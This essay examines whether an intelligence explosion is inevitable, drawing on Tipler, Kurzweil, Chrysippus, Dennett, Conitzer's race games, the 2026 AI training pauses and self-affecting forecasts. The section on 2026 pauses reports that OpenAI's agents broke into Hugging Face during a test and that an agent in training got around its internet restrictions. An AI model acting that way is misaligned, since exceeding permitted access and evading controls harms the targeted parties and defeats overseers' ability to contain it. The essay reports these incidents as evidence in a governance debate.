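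Testing can select for a way of handling Newcomb's problem without anyone programming in a theory of causation. If the predictor scans each candidate's code after it is built, candidates that take one box will average $990,000 and those that take both will average $11,000, so the one-boxers survive. If she scans only their common ancestor, before any of them exist, the closed box has the same contents for all of them, so those that take both boxes score $1,000 more and survive. Testing therefore selects the same peculiar rule that a causal decision theorist would write into its successor.

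## If an explosion is possible, is it inevitable?

Trial and testing can produce a long line of better programs only if somebody pays for the trials and lets them continue. People who expect an intelligence explosion disagree about how much this matters. Four views are common:

- The laws of physics require an explosion, according to the physicist Frank Tipler.
- Long-running technological trends will bring one about, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues.
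- Competition makes one unavoidable, because anyone who holds back will lose to someone who doesn't.
- An explosion will follow if nothing intervenes, which is Chalmers's view.

Chalmers does not claim that an explosion is inevitable, since his condition "absent defeaters" allows for people stopping the process. Prinz (2013) described superintelligence on this argument as "likely, but not quite inevitable", and pointed out that its likelihood depends on how likely defeaters are.

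Prinz thought we could predict one defeater that would prevent an intelligence explosion. He argued that if explosions are likely, one has probably happened already, and we are probably simulations run by superintelligent beings, who would destroy us before we became a threat. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run millions of simulations without watching them, and could take precautions that left them little to fear from us.

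### Does physics require it?

Tipler (2012), in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, claimed that the known laws of physics imply that the explosion "will inevitably come to pass". He added that an ethical system built into rationality will keep the AIs from destroying humanity. Chalmers sets out the argument for inevitability roughly as follows:

1. If the universe expanded forever, its black holes would evaporate. This would violate unitarity, a principle of quantum mechanics that forbids the loss of information.
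2. So the universe must end in collapse.
3. A collapse would contradict the second law of thermodynamics unless there were no event horizons, which are boundaries that no signal can cross.
4. To have no event horizons, space must curve back on itself, and the universe must go through an infinite series of "Kasner crushings", which squeeze it unevenly in different directions.
5. No unintelligent process could produce that series.
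6. No carbon-based life could survive so close to the end.
7. So there must be artificial intelligence.

Chalmers says he lacks the expertise to assess the physics, but he expects most physicists to question whether evaporating black holes violate unitarity, whether the universe must collapse, and whether space must be closed. Astronomers have also had evidence since 1998 that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which makes a collapse look less likely.

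He also objects to the last steps of Tipler's argument. An intelligence that was neither carbon-based nor artificial could produce the crushings just as well, and for all Tipler has shown, an AI no more intelligent than a person could too.

In *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, Tipler answers the point about human-level AI by saying that life near the end of time will have to "diverge in intelligence in order to survive". He says almost all of its computation will take place when the universe is smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atomic nucleus. But this seems to be an argument for unlimited computation rather than greater intelligence, since a machine that does the same thinking faster is no more intelligent as Chalmers uses the term.

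A larger gap is that Tipler's argument requires intelligence only at the end of the universe, billions of years away. Slow improvement over that time would meet that requirement without any explosion. The intelligence also need not descend from us, although *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler, 2007) argues that intelligent life is very rare, which would leave few other candidates.

### Can a trend carry us there?

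In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted how much computing a thousand dollars would buy over the twentieth century. The curve rose exponentially through five kinds of machinery, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and the Depression and two world wars hardly affected it. He extrapolated such trends to the point where computers could emulate a brain, and so predicted human-level AI around 2029, according to the *AGI Safety Literature Review*.

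The *Review* also describes a criticism by Theodore Modis, who argued that a logistic curve fits Kurzweil's data better. A logistic curve looks exponential at first, then bends and levels off. Suppose one quantity doubles every year from a starting value of 1, while another begins in almost the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they stand at 32 and 31, too close to tell apart with ordinary data. After 15 years they stand at 32,768 and 970. Modis's own curve implied that the growth of complexity in the universe should have peaked around 1990. Given what computers have done since then, his result gives little reason to trust extrapolation from either kind of curve.

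Even a trend that has never failed may depend on people's choices. A baker can predict Saturday's bread sales very accurately, yet her customers could all stay at home. Chip makers kept up with Moore's law only by putting far more people and money into research. Kurzweil's curve shows that they kept trying through wars and depressions, but no government set out to stop them, so we can't infer from the curve what would have happened if one had.

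The computer scientist Toby Walsh also says that an explosion is "far from inevitable", but for different reasons. He doubts that improvement would be fast enough, and questions why human-level intelligence should be a special threshold. If he is right, an explosion may not happen even if everybody wants one.

### The idle argument

If determinism is true, the past has already settled whether there will be an explosion, and it may seem pointless to do anything about it. Ancient philosophers called this kind of reasoning the idle argument. Cicero's *On Fate* gives a version addressed to someone who is ill:

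1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

A government could use the same argument to save itself the trouble of regulating AI.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything is fated, but he rejected the argument that this makes action pointless. He held that some outcomes are fated together with the acts that bring them about. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will have him whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must also have an opponent. In the same way, a patient's recovery may be fated along with the call to the doctor.

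The first premise of the idle argument depends on an invalid step from "you will recover" to "you would recover even if you called nobody".

Some outcomes, such as a sunset, don't depend on what people do, and Chrysippus's reply doesn't show otherwise. But an explosion is more like Milo's match, because people have to build the first system and supply its electricity. Tipler's version also needs participants, because in it intelligent life removes the event horizons by "guiding the universe".

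### Avoiding harm in a deterministic world

Daniel Dennett developed a similar reply in his 2003 book *Freedom Evolves*. Since "inevitable" means "unavoidable", he asked what it takes to avoid something. His example of a deterministic world is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other cell dies or stays dead. These rules and the starting pattern determine everything that follows.

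Some patterns travel across the grid and destroy others that they hit. Patterns can also form a working computer, so a designer could in principle build one that detected an approaching threat and moved out of its way. In outline, Dennett argues that:

1. Some deterministic worlds contain systems that avoid harms.
2. Whatever a system avoids is avoidable.
3. So determinism does not make everything inevitable.

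Dennett argues that a batter who ducks makes the future different from what it would have been if she had stood still, even if she was always going to duck and the ball was never going to hit her. She doesn't change the actual future, but nobody can do that in any world, deterministic or not, because the actual future is whatever happens. Evolution has produced organisms that are better and better at avoiding harm, and people can foresee some harms years ahead.

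An incompatibilist can accept that the batter ducked and still deny that she had a choice about it. Dennett's argument also covers only the harms that something avoids, and we worry most about the harms that nobody avoids. If an explosion happens in a deterministic world and goes badly, the consequence argument implies that nobody ever had a choice about it. Dennett would say that people could have prevented it if they would have done so in slightly different circumstances, for example if a warning had reached them a day earlier. The incompatibilist will answer that the question was whether they could have prevented it in the actual circumstances.

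This dispute affects whether engineers who ignored a warning deserve blame. It gives nobody a reason to ignore the warning, because both sides agree that the system would stop if someone cut off its power.

### When should two rivals start?

Competition is a better reason than fate to expect an explosion, because it works through people's choices. If ten companies each have an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. Chalmers thinks it is "probably inevitable" that, as technology progresses, someone will build a more-than-human AI and leave it unconfined.

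In the 2012 symposium, Ben Goertzel proposed to prevent an intelligence explosion with an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would stop anyone from building others until we understood the risks. Chalmers worried that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same level, so a more advanced ordinary AI would already exist by the time the nanny was ready. A huge international project might get there first, but he doubted that such a project was feasible.

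Conitzer, a game theorist, asks whether competition really forces everyone to go ahead. At the AI safety event he attended in October 2026, some people described recursive self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Others rejected the description.

In his model, two parties each decide whether to start. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1. Each start also does expected damage r to both parties, so two starts do damage of 2r. The payoffs to you are:

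| | The other starts | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| You hold back | −r | 0 |

In either column, starting changes your payoff by 1 − r. Conitzer works out the game for three levels of damage.

| Damage r | Both start | Only one starts | Neither starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 each | 3/4 for the starter, −1/4 for the other | 0 each | Both start, and both gain |
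| 3/4 | −1/2 each | 1/4 for the starter, −3/4 for the other | 0 each | Both start, and both lose |
| 3/2 | −2 each | −1/2 for the starter, −3/2 for the other | 0 each | Neither starts |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever r is between 1/2 and 1, as it is at 3/4. With r at 1/4, the parties could avoid starting, but they have no reason to want to. With r at 3/2, starting is a bad idea even for a party that cares only about itself, so they need no treaty as long as they realise how dangerous it is.

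In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to hold back is not enough, because you gain 1/4 by starting even if you are certain that the other side will hold back. The parties can avoid the bad outcome if someone changes the payoffs, for example with a fine of more than 1/4 for starting.

Conitzer then drops the assumption that the risks add up. Perhaps the process either always ends in disaster or never does, no matter who starts it, so a second start adds no danger. He gives the example of two neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, the whole house burns down when either of them lights one.

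When r is 3/2, a party that starts now gets −1/2 whatever the other does. A party that holds back gets 0 if the other also holds back, and −3/2 if the other starts. It is therefore stable for neither party to light candles, since neither wants to be the first. It is also stable for both to light them, since the house will burn down even if one party stops alone.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. On these figures, a side does better by starting if it thinks the chance that the other will start is more than one in three. This version is more hopeful than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither side wants to start once reliable inspection shows each that the other is holding back.

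Conitzer asks how sensible neighbours could both end up lighting candles, and suggests that it happened gradually. At first they lit only tiny candles, which did no harm. When only very large candles were available, each still expected the other to light one. He thinks AI companies may be in this position, since everyone is used to everyone else pushing ahead.

He expects the truth to lie between the two versions. If a second start does half as much damage as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1, and a stag hunt when r is between 1 and 2. When r is above 2, neither party should start.

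Real competition makes the outlook worse, partly because losing the race can itself hurt you. Conitzer assumes that you lose nothing, apart from the risk, if the other side gets the benefits, and says that his argument does not depend on this. But the assumption can matter in particular cases. Suppose the risks add up, r is 3/2, and losing the race lowers your payoff by an extra 1. If the other side starts now, holding back gives you −5/2 and starting as well gives you −2. This turns a game in which nobody should start into a stag hunt, in which you would start if you expected the other side to.

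The parties may also disagree about r. A party that puts it at 1/4 will start. In the flammable house, a neighbour who puts r at 3/2 will then start too, despite thinking that starting is a terrible idea.

### Pauses and politics in 2026

Several AI companies slowed down during 2026. In June, Anthropic described recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable" in a post on the subject. Scientific American reports that the company floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modeled on nuclear missile treaties. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

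OpenAI was the first of the two to interrupt its training. According to the company's "Path to Astra", it stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. In September, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident that it had better safeguards.

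In the same month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing risks can keep up, though progress would "still seem fast". His essay came a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, quit and accused them of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly agreed with Amodei.

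President Trump rejected a slowdown and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. According to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026), he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he sees AI as a contest with China. In terms of Conitzer's game, Trump believes that r is low and that losing would be very bad, and either belief is a reason to start. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though ETV Bharat reported that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

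Garekar thought Congress was unlikely to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that by the end of November, sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public concern about AI had made such laws more likely.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay, and that the company would extend the delay if safeguards were not good enough by January.

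Amodei also proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Anthropic adopted its own wait of only 14 days.

### A delay or a different path?

Postponing a single training run by six weeks delays an explosion by six weeks, whereas a waiting period applies to every round of improvement and so sets a minimum generation time.

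| Wait in each round | 49 rounds of 10% | 7 rounds that each double ability |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.9 years | 3 months |
| 60 days | 8 years | 14 months |
| 90 days | 12 years | 21 months |

These are minimum times, counting only the waits. While such a rule lasted, it would prevent a series of ever shorter rounds like Solomonoff's. But if each round brought a large enough gain, people would still have little time to react. Companies could also keep working during the wait, using human researchers and older models. And a law passed by Congress would not bind a Chinese company.

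*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) provides some support for waiting periods. Luuk simulated agents that search for improvements by testing one idea after another. In a purely digital setting, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps required authorisation, its advantage fell to 2.8 times, because intelligence did not shorten the wait. However, the simulation assumed that agents cannot get around the authorisation, and OpenAI's agent did get around its internet restrictions.

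The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that people have some control over the timing of AI development. Companies postponed training they could have carried out, and at least some gave up part of a commercial lead to do so. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

They are much weaker evidence that anyone can prevent an explosion. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August, and Anthropic's delay was due to end in January. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence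 and so encourages others to race. In a stag hunt, each company's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, so this encouragement could matter more than a six-week pause.

Other proposals would change where development ends up. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. By early December 2026, neither proposal had become law. So far, the companies have delayed development without clearly changing its direction.

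A delay can still make a lasting difference if people use it. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, so the model it trains in January may differ from the one it would have trained in November. Delays can also add up, and if people kept postponing an explosion, it would never happen.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Most of these decisions were responses to predictions. A forecast of an explosion can affect its own accuracy if it leads people to act. In their 1954 paper "The Predictability of Social Events", the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public prediction can exist even when people read it and react, provided that their reaction varies continuously with the prediction and the possible outcomes lie within fixed bounds.

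Suppose that a trusted forecaster announces a probability p of an explosion by 2035. The higher the figure, the more people do to prevent one, so that the actual probability becomes

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

If the forecaster announces an 80% probability of an explosion, the alarm reduces the actual probability to 32%. If she announces 20%, people relax and the actual probability is 68%. If she announces 50%, the actual probability is also 50%, so the forecast is correct. At least one correct forecast exists whenever the actual probability, f(p), is a continuous function of the announced probability, p. At p = 0 the actual probability cannot be below the forecast, and at p = 1 it cannot be above it, so the two must be equal for some p from 0 to 1.

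People's reactions are not always so smooth. Suppose governments ban the research if the forecast is above 50% and otherwise do nothing, and the probability of an explosion is 10% with a ban and 80% without one. Any forecast above 50% is too high, because it brings about the ban and the probability is then 10%. Any forecast of 50% or less is too low, because the probability stays at 80%. No announced forecast can be correct, however much the forecaster knows. She is in the same position as someone trying to announce the decision of a program that always does the opposite of what is announced.

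In Conitzer's flammable house, more than one forecast can come true. With r at 3/2, each neighbour lights candles if the chance of the other doing so is above one in three. If both trust a forecaster, they light candles when she says they certainly will, and don't when she says they certainly won't. Her choice of forecast therefore decides whether the house is at risk. Telling AI companies that their rivals will inevitably start recursive self-improvement could similarly make the prediction come true.

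A forecaster can avoid much of this trouble by saying what she assumes people will do. In the example of the ban, she could say the probability is 80% without a ban and 10% with one. Both statements remain true however governments react. If she also thinks a ban has a 30% chance, her overall forecast is 59%, and readers can see how much of it depends on a political guess.

Estimates of how likely an explosion is with and without a ban should reflect what the ban would do, which past associations may not reveal. If governments restricted research only when an explosion looked close, explosions might be more common under restrictions even if the restrictions made them less likely. "Absent defeaters" also states an assumption, but it groups nuclear war with an act of Congress, and a legislator deciding how to vote needs a separate estimate of the act's effect.
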